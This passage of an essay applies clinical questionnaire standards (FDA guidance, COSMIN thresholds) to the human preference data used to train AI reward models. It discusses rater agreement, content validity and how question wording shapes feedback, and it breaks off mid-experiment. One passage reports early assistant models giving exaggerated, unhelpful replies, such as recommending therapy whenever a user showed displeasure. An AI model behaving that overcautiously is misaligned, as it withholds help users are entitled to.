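# Patient-reported outcome standards applied to the human feedback that trains AI

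## How patient questionnaires and preference datasets turn judgements into numbers

Human feedback is the record of people's judgements about a model's outputs, such as which of two they preferred, how many points out of five they gave, or whether they pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers train models on these records through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards outputs that people are likely to prefer. Medicine keeps similar records. Researchers running clinical trials ask patients how tired or nauseous they feel, because no blood test can show this. They turn the answers into scores and compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. These scores can support claims on a drug's label, and clinical researchers have developed standards for showing that a questionnaire measures what its makers say it measures.

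### What medicine expects of a questionnaire

*COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* (Prinsen, Mokkink and colleagues, 2018) defines a patient-reported outcome as any aspect of health that patients assess themselves, without anyone else interpreting their answers. A patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) is the standardised questionnaire that collects it. A PROM has fixed instructions, a fixed scoring rule and fixed items, each made up of a question and its answer options. The quality that its score is meant to reflect is called the construct.

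The National Cancer Institute's *PRO-CTCAE® Items-English (Universal)* (2023) is a library of questions about the side effects of cancer treatment. In a typical item, patients rate the severity of their "fatigue, tiredness, or lack of energy" at its worst in the last 7 days as None, Mild, Moderate, Severe or Very severe. Because the item specifies the worst severity, a patient who was exhausted on Tuesday but has felt fine since should rate Tuesday's fatigue. A separate item covers interference with daily activities, so a patient whose fatigue was mild should answer "Mild" even if it kept them from cooking.

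A scoring rule then converts the chosen word into a number. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on choosing and building measures for clinical trials, gives the example of a nausea item whose four options, from none to severe, become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The guidance covers four types of clinical outcome assessment, which differ in who or what supplies the report:

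- Patient-reported: the patient describes their own symptoms or functioning.
- Observer-reported: a parent, caregiver or other non-clinician records what they see in everyday life.
- Clinician-reported: a trained professional applies medical judgement, for instance to the severity of a skin lesion.
- Performance: the patient carries out a standard task, such as walking for six minutes, and somebody records the result.

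The boundaries between the four types matter to FDA. A mother can report how often her child scratched, but FDA strongly discourages asking her how badly the child itched, since only the child knows that. Raters of AI outputs don't fit neatly into any of the types, because they report on a text rather than on anyone's health.

Many PROMs combine several items into one score, and FDA wants the sponsor (usually the company running the trial) to explain why the items can be combined. Under a reflective model, a single underlying quality causes all the answers. For example, people with strong legs have little trouble walking a block or climbing stairs, so answers to those two items should correlate. Under a composite model, the items jointly define the construct, as washing, dressing and eating define basic daily living, and the answers need not correlate. One item is enough for a narrow construct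 such as worst pain in the past day, but a broad one such as physical function needs items covering each of its important parts.

To show that a measure is fit for purpose, the sponsor names the construct, which FDA calls the "concept of interest", and the context of use, meaning the population, setting and decision the score will be used for. The sponsor then argues for up to eight propositions, which FDA letters A to H.

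| | What the sponsor argues | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A | This type of assessment suits the construct | Reasons for preferring it to the other three types |
| B | The measure covers all important parts of the construct | Interviews with patients; expert judgement where the construct lies far from daily experience |
| C | Staff administer the measure properly | A user manual, completed training, checks during the trial |
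| D | People understand the instructions and items as the developer meant them | Cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they read an item and arrived at an answer |
| E | The scoring method suits the construct | A stated measurement model and evidence for its assumptions |
| F | Other influences do not distort the scores too much | Comparisons across demographic groups; studies of recall, fatigue and expectation |
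| G | Measurement error does not dominate the scores | Repeat tests on stable patients; agreement between raters |
| H | Scores correspond to something that matters in patients' lives | Correlations with related measures; comparisons of groups known to differ |

FDA recommends these components but does not require them. Its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, sponsors may take another approach that meets the statutes, and "should" in FDA documents marks a recommendation. Some measures need fewer than eight components and some need more. FDA weighs the evidence for each component against the uncertainty about it, so obvious components need much less support than doubtful ones. For component G, it is more accurate to say that FDA expects the sponsor to show evidence than that a questionnaire "must meet" the component.

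FDA has also changed how it describes validity. The field used to divide validity into kinds, such as content, convergent and known-groups validity. FDA now follows the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, and treats validity as a single property, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score in a particular way for a particular use. The older kinds now serve as sources of evidence within a single argument. A claim that a questionnaire is valid must therefore specify how its scores will be interpreted and used. FDA warns that changing an item's recall period from one day to seven may in effect create a new measure that needs its own evidence. It also advises against first using a new or heavily modified measure in the trial meant to support approval, because by then it is too late to learn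 that the measure does not work.

### The COSMIN thresholds

FDA sets few numerical pass marks, so clinical researchers turn for them to COSMIN (COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments), an initiative that publishes methods for comparing PROMs. COSMIN groups the properties of PROMs into three domains. The first is reliability, and *Patient-reported outcome measures for patients with meniscal tears* quotes COSMIN's definition of it as the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences among patients. The rest of the variation is measurement error. Validity is how well an instrument measures the construct it claims to measure, and responsiveness is its ability to detect change in that construct over time. *Measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures used in rehabilitation of adults* explains that responsiveness could be called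 a form of validity, and that COSMIN lists it separately only because it takes two measurements at different times.

The current criteria come from Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024), in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*. A reviewer rates each property as sufficient, insufficient or indeterminate, and these are the main conditions for "sufficient":

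| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Items are relevant, no key concept is missing, patients understand the wording |
| Structural validity | Answers group into the dimensions that theory predicts (for example, comparative fit index above 0.95) |
| Internal consistency | Cronbach's alpha at least 0.70, with evidence that the items share one dimension |
| Measurement invariance | No important differential item functioning (McFadden's R² below 0.02) |
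| Reliability | Intraclass correlation, kappa or ordinary correlation at least 0.70 |
| Measurement error | Smallest detectable change below minimal important change |
| Criterion validity | Correlation with a gold standard at least 0.70, or area under the curve at least 0.70 |
| Construct validity | At least 75% of results agree with hypotheses set in advance |
| Responsiveness | At least 75% of results agree with such hypotheses, or area under the curve at least 0.70 |

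Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to several items rise and fall together, so it needs at least two items. Kappa measures agreement between two sets of answers, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, and its weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numerical scores. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people with the same level of the construct answer an item differently depending on their group, for instance because a translated word is stronger than the original. The area under the curve is the probability that the instrument ranks a randomly chosen person who has the condition above a randomly chosen person who lacks it.

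The condition on measurement error is that the smallest detectable change must be smaller than the minimal important change. The smallest detectable change is the smallest change in one person's score that exceeds the noise, and the minimal important change is the smallest change that matters to patients. Suppose an improvement of 5 points on a 100-point fatigue scale matters to patients, but their scores vary by up to 8 points when their fatigue has not changed. A 5-point improvement in one patient's score could then be noise.

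Version 2.0 keeps every 0.70 cut-off from 2018, along with the limits for DIF and for measurement error. The only existing figure that changed is the chi-square criterion for the fit of item response theory models (statistical models that link a person's level of the construct to each answer), which rose from 0.001 to 0.01. Mokkink and colleagues added a row for content validity and rules for exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of related items. They also relaxed the reliability row slightly by allowing unweighted kappa and Pearson or Spearman correlations, where the 2018 version required an intraclass correlation or weighted kappa.

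No experiment established 0.70 as the threshold rather than 0.65 or 0.80. The criteria come from earlier lists and a consensus exercise, and Mokkink and colleagues write that they revised the guideline mainly through discussions among themselves, "in the absence of empirical evidence". A reliability of 0.70 still leaves 30% of the variation in scores to error, and a correlation of 0.70 with a gold standard means that the two share about half of their variance. These are sensible conventions that let reviewers compare instruments on equal terms, but a score of 0.68 doesn't show that an instrument is poor.

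Most clinical questionnaires don't meet the standard either, but medicine has an agreed way to check whether they do. Mokkink and colleagues cite a review that found 116 PROMs for quality of life in people with diabetes, 54 of them specific to the disease. Only 27% of the disease-specific ones had sufficient content validity, the property that COSMIN ranks first.

### From paired outputs to a trained model

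When a program can check a model's output, such as the answer to a sum or a piece of code, training can reward the model by rule, without human judgement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset released by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity no rule can verify. Developers use RLHF for work of that sort.

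The process has three steps. First, a developer gathers prompts, generates two outputs for each, and asks raters (anyone, paid or unpaid, whose judgement of an output is recorded) which they prefer. The developer then uses those answers to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would judge an output. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a number instead of text. Finally, the model under training, called the policy, generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs with higher scores. A quirk in the raters' answers can therefore spread through the reward model to these new outputs, most of which nobody reads.

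The link between a choice and a number is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents as the standard basis for a reward model. Each output has a hidden strength, and the observed choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(rater prefers A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

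When a = 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73 if b = 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.95 if b = −1.

In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, summed over all pairs (*HPS*, 2025). In the first example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The penalty is larger when the rater chooses the response with the lower score, and training on that choice moves the two scores closer together.

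The formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores, so outputs at 102 and 101 have the same odds as outputs at 2 and 1. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and no point that means "good enough". The formula also has no term for the rater. If half the raters always prefer brief outputs and the other half always prefer long ones, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared score for each output, even though each rater may be perfectly consistent.

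### Who gives the answers, and in what form

The simplest form of feedback is a forced choice. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters saw two long research reports side by side, picked one, and typed the main reason. They had practised beforehand to reach a shared understanding of four quality dimensions, but nobody told them how to weigh these against each other.

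Graded preferences also record how strong a preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave participants five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ratings involve no comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had raters from Prolific, an online recruitment service, score the overall quality of single outputs from 1 to 5. In other tasks it asked for strong or weak preferences between pairs, and it collected 31,250 answers in all. Some datasets, such as PRISM (2024), use a scale of 1 to 100. Ordinary users mostly give the least detailed feedback, a thumbs up or thumbs down on one output, in passing and without instructions.

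The same click can also mean different things depending on the instructions raters receive. The 3,603 raters in five countries who contributed to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to follow their own opinion. The paper contrasts this with the more usual practice, in which raters apply somebody else's rubric and their choices are still called preference data.

Leading developers draw on several of these groups at once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, mentions workers from data work platforms who do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and the company's own products among Anthropic's data sources. Specialists also contribute. Two contractors said that building prototypes and reviewing code for Anthropic's coding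 tool paid $280 a task, according to a Business Insider report relayed by dev.ua.

NVIDIA's account of HelpSteer3-Preference describes the procedure in much more detail. Wang and colleagues took real prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and paired outputs from 17 models popular in August 2024. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and code to people with software engineering experience. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first output is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. They could also mark both outputs as invalid.

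The team then removed every pair that any rater had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three answers that agreed most closely and rounded their average to a whole number, but discarded the pair if those three answers lay more than two points apart. If five raters answer +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the rule keeps the first three and the label becomes +2, meaning that the second output is better. The label doesn't record that two of the five raters thought the opposite, one of them strongly.

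On the 40,476 pairs that remained after filtering, weighted kappa was 0.89, above COSMIN's minimum of 0.70. Wang and colleagues credit the figure partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. Because the filtering selected answers that agreed, the figure must be higher than the agreement among raters. Reviewers would probably object if a clinical researcher discarded the patients with the least consistent answers before computing reliability. However, NVIDIA's team was aiming for a clean training signal, and it reports the filtering openly.

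The team also checked whether raters favoured whichever output came first, and found almost no such bias. The average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.95. But answers clustered near −2 and +2 in the subsets that Scale AI handled, and near zero in the multilingual subset, which Translated handled. Wang and colleagues suggest that one contractor may have trained its raters to give bolder judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the outputs closer in quality. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, but a test for measurement invariance is designed to do so.

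NVIDIA's checks on agreement and position bias correspond to parts of FDA's components G and F. Which checks from the full range of clinical standards have developers and researchers run on feedback data, and what did they find?

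## What human feedback is supposed to measure

Clinical reviewers read a questionnaire's items before they look at statistics on its scores. Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues (2018), in *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, define content validity as how adequately an instrument's content reflects the construct. It has three parts:

- Relevance: the items belong to the construct and suit the people, setting and period in question.
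- Comprehensiveness: no key part of the construct is missing.
- Comprehensibility: people understand the instructions, items and answer options as the developer meant them.

*The Practical and Social Functioning (PSF) scale*, a paper on an instrument for people with serious mental illness, reports that the instrument is relevant and comprehensible but probably not comprehensive, because it has no items on newer parts of social life such as social media.

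COSMIN puts content validity first because good statistics can't make up for the wrong content. If a fatigue questionnaire asks only about sleepiness, patients may answer it consistently from week to week, and the items may correlate well, but the score won't reflect the fatigue of a patient whose muscles give out by noon. Terwee and colleagues point out that researchers can measure an incomplete or incorrect construct very reliably. Prinsen and colleagues tell reviewers to skip the remaining properties and go straight to a recommendation if high-quality evidence shows that a questionnaire's content is insufficient.

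The detailed criteria rest on expert opinion. Terwee and colleagues consulted 159 experts over four rounds and required 67% agreement. Clinical researchers often fail to meet these criteria. *A critical evaluation of the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of questionnaires for children with cancer, found that studies seldom covered all three parts of content validity equally and examined comprehensiveness least often.

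A developer applying this standard to the question "Which output is better?" would first have to name the construct the question is meant to measure. They would also have to state the context of use: who the users are, what they ask about, who rates the outputs, and whether the answers will train a model, compare two releases or monitor a live product. FDA advises questionnaire developers to document the intended meaning of each item so that interviewers can compare it with what people understood. An AI developer would need the same record to tell whether a rater has misunderstood "better".

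Some developers have deliberately left open the meaning of the qualities they ask people to judge. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what helpfulness and harmlessness meant. The company hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly validated dataset.

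### One request, three outputs

Suppose a person writes to a chatbot, "I lost my job on Friday. What should I do?" The model produces three responses. The first explains how unemployment benefit, severance pay and health insurance work. The second acknowledges the shock and says that losing a job doesn't make a person worth less. The third lists five actions for the coming week, starting with a benefit claim.

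Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If asked which response is most helpful, these raters could each choose a different one. Each might also make the same choice again next month, so checking their consistency would not reveal the difference. Tests for differential item functioning can show whether groups of raters differ in this way.

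"Better" is even vaguer, because it leaves open whose point of view counts. The table lists four readings, with one plausible set of facts for each.

| What "better" means | Facts of the case | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's taste | The rater likes detail and dislikes sympathy from a machine | Informative |
| The user's benefit | The user would otherwise miss the deadline for claiming benefit | List of actions |
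| The quality of the text | The consoling output is the best written of the three | Consoling |
| Compliance with the developer's guidelines | The guidelines reward complete information | Informative |

Whether a rater can be wrong depends on which of these readings applies. Raters are the authority on their own taste, but they can easily be wrong about the user's benefit, which may not be clear for weeks. An editor could correct them on the quality of the text, and the developer could correct them on the guidelines. Two raters may therefore disagree because their tastes differ, because one misjudged what would help the user, or because one didn't follow the instructions, and the recorded choice looks the same in all three cases.

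Written guidelines narrow the choice, but they also change the construct being measured. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which describes feedback for models that handle images as well as text, has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 on the quality, clarity and completeness of the information. Raters must ignore safety and ethics and give 0 to an output that lacks depth and detail, so the consoling output would probably get 0. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a broader definition, under which a helpful model completes tasks, answers questions, asks follow-up questions when necessary and redirects ill-informed requests. By that definition, a fourth output that asked whether the person had resigned or been laid off might rank above all three, since the answer can affect what they are entitled to.

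### How far principles settle the choice

Buyl and colleagues measured how much room such principles leave to raters, which they call "discretion" by analogy with judges, who must also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. They studied two datasets of human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Neither came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the team borrowed 21 from an earlier project that had collected them from the public. For each pair of outputs, they asked GPT-4o which one better followed each principle, or whether the principle favoured neither.

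Each pair then fell into one of three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favoured an output and none favoured the other. In conflicts, which made up 15–20% of pairs, principles favoured different outputs. In the rest, no principle favoured either output.

When the principles agreed on which output was better, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data. In the PKU data, they did so in 14.4% of cases for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

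That word is too strong, because the team chose the 21 principles afterwards, so the raters could hardly have broken them knowingly, and a rater may have had a good reason that was not on the list. The "consensus" also came from GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o's own choices contradicted it less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so in 9.3% of cases in the Anthropic data and DeepSeek-V3's in 15.6%. So some of the 28.9% is probably disagreement with GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging an output against a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion.

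When principles conflicted, raters of the Anthropic data sided most often with those against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often with those in favor of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This fits a dataset that Anthropic collected to reduce harm. But raters didn't side with any principle every time, so even in this dataset "better" meant a mix of principles in proportions nobody had written down.

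More detailed guidelines would not remove the problem. Buyl and colleagues explain that adding principles leaves fewer pairs that no principle covers, but probably creates more conflicts. Making principles more specific reduces conflicts, but may leave more pairs uncovered. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each choice as an act of interpretation, in which the rater works out what the user wanted and decides which principles apply and which takes priority. A developer can still record how raters are supposed to do this and check whether they do.

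### Whether the score describes the output or the rater

When a patient answers "Severe" to a question about fatigue, the score describes the patient. When a rater gives the consoling output 4 out of 5, the score usually describes the output. The roles have changed: the output takes the patient's place as the thing measured, and the rater becomes part of the instrument. A simple model of a rating is

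rating = quality of the output + rater's severity + rater's taste for this output + noise

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything lower, or higher, than other raters do. A developer who wants to measure output quality treats the last three terms as error. Researchers studying plural values, however, want to measure the rater's taste. The five-country dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, whose raters followed their own opinions, can serve this purpose.

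Suppose ten people rate the consoling output, and five give it 5 while five give it 1. Treated as measurements of the output, these ratings average 3 with a lot of error, but they may also show that the raters form two groups with clear and opposite views. Anyone who calls the data "reliable" therefore has to specify whether they reliably describe the output or the raters.

Some statistical models build in the first view. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtitled *A Statistical Perspective*, describes a common extension of the preference model that gives each rater j a "rationality" parameter, β_j. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives

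P(rater j prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j(a − b)))

where a and b are the outputs' scores. If A's score is one point higher, a rater with β = 3 chooses A 95% of the time, a rater with β = 1 does so 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 0 might as well toss a coin. This helps a developer to find careless raters. But suppose most raters favour lists of actions and one always prefers consolation. The model can explain that person's choices only by giving them a β near or below zero. It would treat someone with a firm and consistent taste as unreliable.

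The change of roles also complicates the comparison with FDA's four types of assessment. Each source of feedback has a nearest equivalent:

- **Users** resemble patients. The person who lost their job knows whether the output comforted them. But they may press thumbs up within a minute, long before they know whether the advice worked, and they may not notice a legal error.
- **Crowd annotators** resemble observers when they report something anyone could see, such as a missing deadline. When they guess how a stranger would feel about an output, they are closer to the mother who reports how badly her child itches, which FDA calls a proxy report and discourages. NVIDIA's raters, who judged outputs to other people's prompts, were often in this position.
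- **Experts** resemble clinicians. An employment lawyer can judge whether the advice on severance pay is correct. But clinicians observe the patient, while the lawyer sees only a two-sentence prompt.
- **Task results** resemble performance tests. In medicine the patient performs the task. With AI it may be the model, as when its code passes a test, or the user, as when the person files a benefit claim. These results describe different things.

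The type of measure affects which evidence a developer needs. The FDA lists agreement between raters as relevant evidence for clinician-reported measures but not for patient-reported ones, because only the patient can feel their own pain. By the same logic, lawyers rating an answer about severance pay should agree, but users can differ about which output comforted them.

*Content validity of mobility measures in arthrogryposis multiplex congenita*, a study of measures for a joint condition present from birth, has already applied COSMIN's content standards for patient-reported measures to clinician-reported ones, with minor adaptations. The adaptations for AI will have to be larger, because clinician-reported measures still describe a patient, while most of the human feedback that trains AI describes a text.

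### One quality or a sum of parts

A developer who has named the construct must also decide whether to treat it as one quality that causes the answers (a reflective model) or as a combination of its parts (a composite model). The standard way of training a reward model is reflective in form, because the Bradley-Terry model attributes raters' choices to a single hidden strength in each output. But a rater who picks an overall winner among the three outputs is probably weighing accuracy, warmth and practicality against each other, which is closer to a composite model. The rater chooses the weights, may change them from one prompt to the next, and doesn't report them.

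Adding up the scores on a rubric makes the weights visible. Suppose a rater scores each output from 0 to 3 on three criteria:

| Output | Information | Consolation | Practicality | Sum | Sum with information doubled | Sum with consolation doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | **7** | 4 |
| Consoling | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | **7** |
| List of actions | 1 | 1 | 3 | **5** | 6 | 6 |

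The list wins if the three criteria count equally, but doubling the weight of one criterion can make either of the other outputs win. Using a plain sum therefore means judging that all the criteria matter equally. FDA asks sponsors to justify such judgements, for instance with evidence that patients consider all the activities in a measure equally important for independent living. A rubric for advice would need similar evidence from people who ask for advice.

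Developers can also, in effect, set weights without noticing, through the mix of prompts they train on. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. They would presumably have done so for our job-seeker. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

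The choice of model also determines which statistics make sense. Cronbach's alpha suits a reflective scale. In the rubric above, scores for information and consolation move in opposite directions, so alpha would be low, but a low alpha is not a defect in a composite scale. Prinsen and colleagues tell reviewers to skip the checks on internal structure for composite scales.

One item is sometimes enough. "Does this output state the deadline for claiming benefit?" is as narrow as FDA's example of worst pain in the past day. "Which of these would you rather receive?" is also enough if the developer wants to know only which output people would choose. It is not enough to measure helpfulness, which has several parts that one choice can't separate.

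### The argument for importing clinical standards

The case for applying clinical standards to human feedback has three premises: training treats people's answers as measurements, measurements with serious consequences need evidence that they measure what their users claim, and most of that evidence is missing for human feedback. If all three are true, developers should gather the kind of evidence that medicine expects.

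#### Does training treat answers as measurements?

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

One view is that feedback is a vote. An election is legitimate if the right people could vote and officials counted the votes fairly, whether or not the ballots accurately measure the quality of the candidates. On this view, rater agreement hardly matters, but the choice of raters matters a great deal. Some preference data could work this way, but common practice is very different. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI once selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. NVIDIA's team discarded the answers that agreed least with the others. Neither practice would be acceptable in an election.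 A reward model also predicts judgements of outputs that no rater has seen, so it produces estimates rather than a count of votes.

Feedback might instead be instruction, with raters as teachers, and there is some evidence that raters see it this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to learn. A rater might prefer the consoling output but choose the list because they think a chatbot should be practical. The training formula treats that choice as a noisy reading of the output's strength, whatever the rater intended. The instruction view may therefore be right about some raters without refuting the premise, which concerns what training does with their answers. It gives developers another reason to find out what raters think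 they are doing.

The strongest objection is that feedback is only a training signal, so it doesn't matter what the answers meant if the resulting model is good. One of Hatgis-Kessell's experiments supports this view. Ten people learned to judge short drives across a grid by adding up the points won and lost along the way. Their choices followed that rule more closely than a control group's did, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to near-optimal driving less often than those learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a limitation of the rule itself.

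However, the researchers could see that the result was worse because they had designed the game and knew the true value of every move. Nobody knows the true value of advice about losing a job in this way. Developers often test whether a new model gives better advice by asking people to rate its outputs, or by having another model imitate such ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that benchmarks, harm ratings and AI judges also rely on human judgements that their users assume to be stable. If raters mistake a reassuring tone for sound advice, they will do so in both training and evaluation, and the model will appear to have improved.

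The objection is therefore strongest where success can be tested independently, as it often can for code and mathematics, because developers can then judge feedback by its results. If the test is another round of ratings, anyone who holds the training-signal view still has to explain what those ratings measure.

#### Does the measurement need evidence?

Averaging many thousands of answers removes random error, but it preserves any error that most raters share. If most of them overlook missing deadlines, collecting more answers will only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Developers could still reply that existing methods already produce useful models.

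A more serious objection is that testing every question on every group of raters would be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how much checking it takes to improve the data meaningfully, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers based on those checks makes reward models better. FDA's practice of matching evidence to uncertainty is a sensible guide, and the agency may also consider the burden of collecting more evidence. A developer needs almost no evidence to ask raters which output is shorter, but much more to use their choices to decide how a model should talk to people in distress.

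#### Is the evidence missing?

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. They concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for outsiders to evaluate deployed systems in terms of plural values. Companies may have done more checks than they publish, so the third premise is well supported only as a claim about public evidence.

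Developers sometimes report how well raters agreed, as NVIDIA did, but the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied lacked a full list of the principles that guided them. Agreement is easier to calculate than content validity is to establish, because it requires only the answers. A kappa of 0.89 shows that the remaining answers were close to each other, but not whether the raters were agreeing about the user's benefit, the quality of the prose or the developer's instructions.

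## How the wording of the question changes the feedback

To find out what raters were agreeing about, we need to study how they interpret a question and choose an answer, a process survey methodologists have studied for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that collecting labels for AI, including human feedback for reinforcement learning, is enough like running a web survey for the same theory to apply.

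### Four steps from question to answer

In the survey response model, a person understands the question and its options, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and reports that judgement by picking an option. People can also return to an earlier step, for instance when the options make them reread the question.

In the example of the person who lost their job on Friday, suppose a rater sees the informative output and the list of actions and is asked, "Which output is better?"

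| Step | What the rater does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Decides what "better" means | Thinks of writing quality when the developer meant usefulness |
| Recall | Brings to mind both outputs and any relevant knowledge | Has forgotten the benefit deadline in the first output by the end of the second |
| Judge | Weighs the merits of each output | Stops at the first visible difference, such as length |
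| Report | Picks an option | Thinks the outputs are equally good but has no button for that |

A patient filling in a fatigue questionnaire has to recall the past week, but a rater can reread the outputs, so a rater's mistakes at the second step probably come more from haste or from not knowing the subject.

People often settle on an answer that is good enough instead of working through all four steps, which survey researchers call "satisficing." Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people did not read every option in a tick-all-that-apply list. People also tend to skip instructions and linked definitions, especially when they believe they already know the term. Most raters believe they know what "helpful" means, so long guidelines may affect their answers less than the developer expects. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting any definition in the question itself, in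 language that an eighth-grader can read. They note that the rating screen for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, put extra information on three questions behind links or pop-ups.

Earlier items can also affect later answers. A mediocre output may look good after a terrible one. Opinion questions are especially prone to these context effects because people often form the opinion only when asked. Showing outputs in random order spreads the effect evenly but doesn't remove it.

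The missing "don't know" button at the last step is easy to add. Survey researchers have long argued over whether this option lets people avoid the effort of answering. In one labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, half the labellers had the option. Fewer than 3% used it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

### Asking people what they thought the question meant

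Medicine checks the first step mainly through cognitive interviews. An interviewer gives the item to people from the target population, asks what they took it to mean and how they reached their answer, and compares this with the meaning the developer wrote down beforehand. The FDA calls such interviews the most straightforward support for its component D and wants them to cover the range of literacy and numeracy among the patients. The interviews can also show which days a patient had in mind when answering about "the past week", or whether the questionnaire tired the patient.

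An AI developer could interview a few dozen raters this way before collecting any data. The interviewer might ask a rater who has just chosen the list of actions what made it better, and whom they imagined reading it. If the rater says that it looked more professional, they were judging presentation. A few dozen interviews can't establish how common that reading of the question is, but they can reveal it while the question is still easy to change. NVIDIA's raters gave a sentence or two of reasons for each choice, which is useful but may not show how they understood the question.

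Interviews also help to find double-barrelled items, which ask about more than one thing. FDA tells developers to avoid them. An example is "Which output is more helpful and harmless?" Suppose the job-seeker asks next whether to cash in a pension to cover the rent. One output explains exactly how to withdraw the money. The other urges them to wait and speak to an adviser first. A rater may find the first more helpful and the second more harmless, but can record only one choice, and the AI developer can't tell whether that choice was based on helpfulness or harmlessness.

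The usual remedy is to ask two questions. Anthropic's team kept separate comparison data for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The *Safe RLHF-V* guidelines go further and tell raters to ignore safety when scoring helpfulness. But clarity and completeness, which both count towards helpfulness in those guidelines, can also conflict. For example, a complete answer about pensions may be hard to follow. After the question is split, the developer still has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, but can write down a decision that raters previously made silently.

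### When a new wording makes a new measure

Survey researchers have found that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, though the two questions are logical opposites. Clinical developers are therefore wary of even small edits. According to FDA, changes to the instructions, wording, answer options, item order, recall period, format or scoring method may matter. Moving a paper questionnaire with several items on a page to a tablet that shows one item per screen is unlikely to alter scores, but lengthening the recall period may in effect create a new measure. The evidence FDA expects depends on the type of change.

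By this standard, a developer who replaces "Which output is better?" with "Which output would you rather receive?" should not assume the old and new answers are interchangeable. Pooling them may combine measures of two different constructs in one dataset.

### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could make people's choices better match the rule that a training algorithm assumes. Participants first learned a game in which a delivery van drives across a grid. In the basic version, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then compared pairs of short drives, mostly three moves long.

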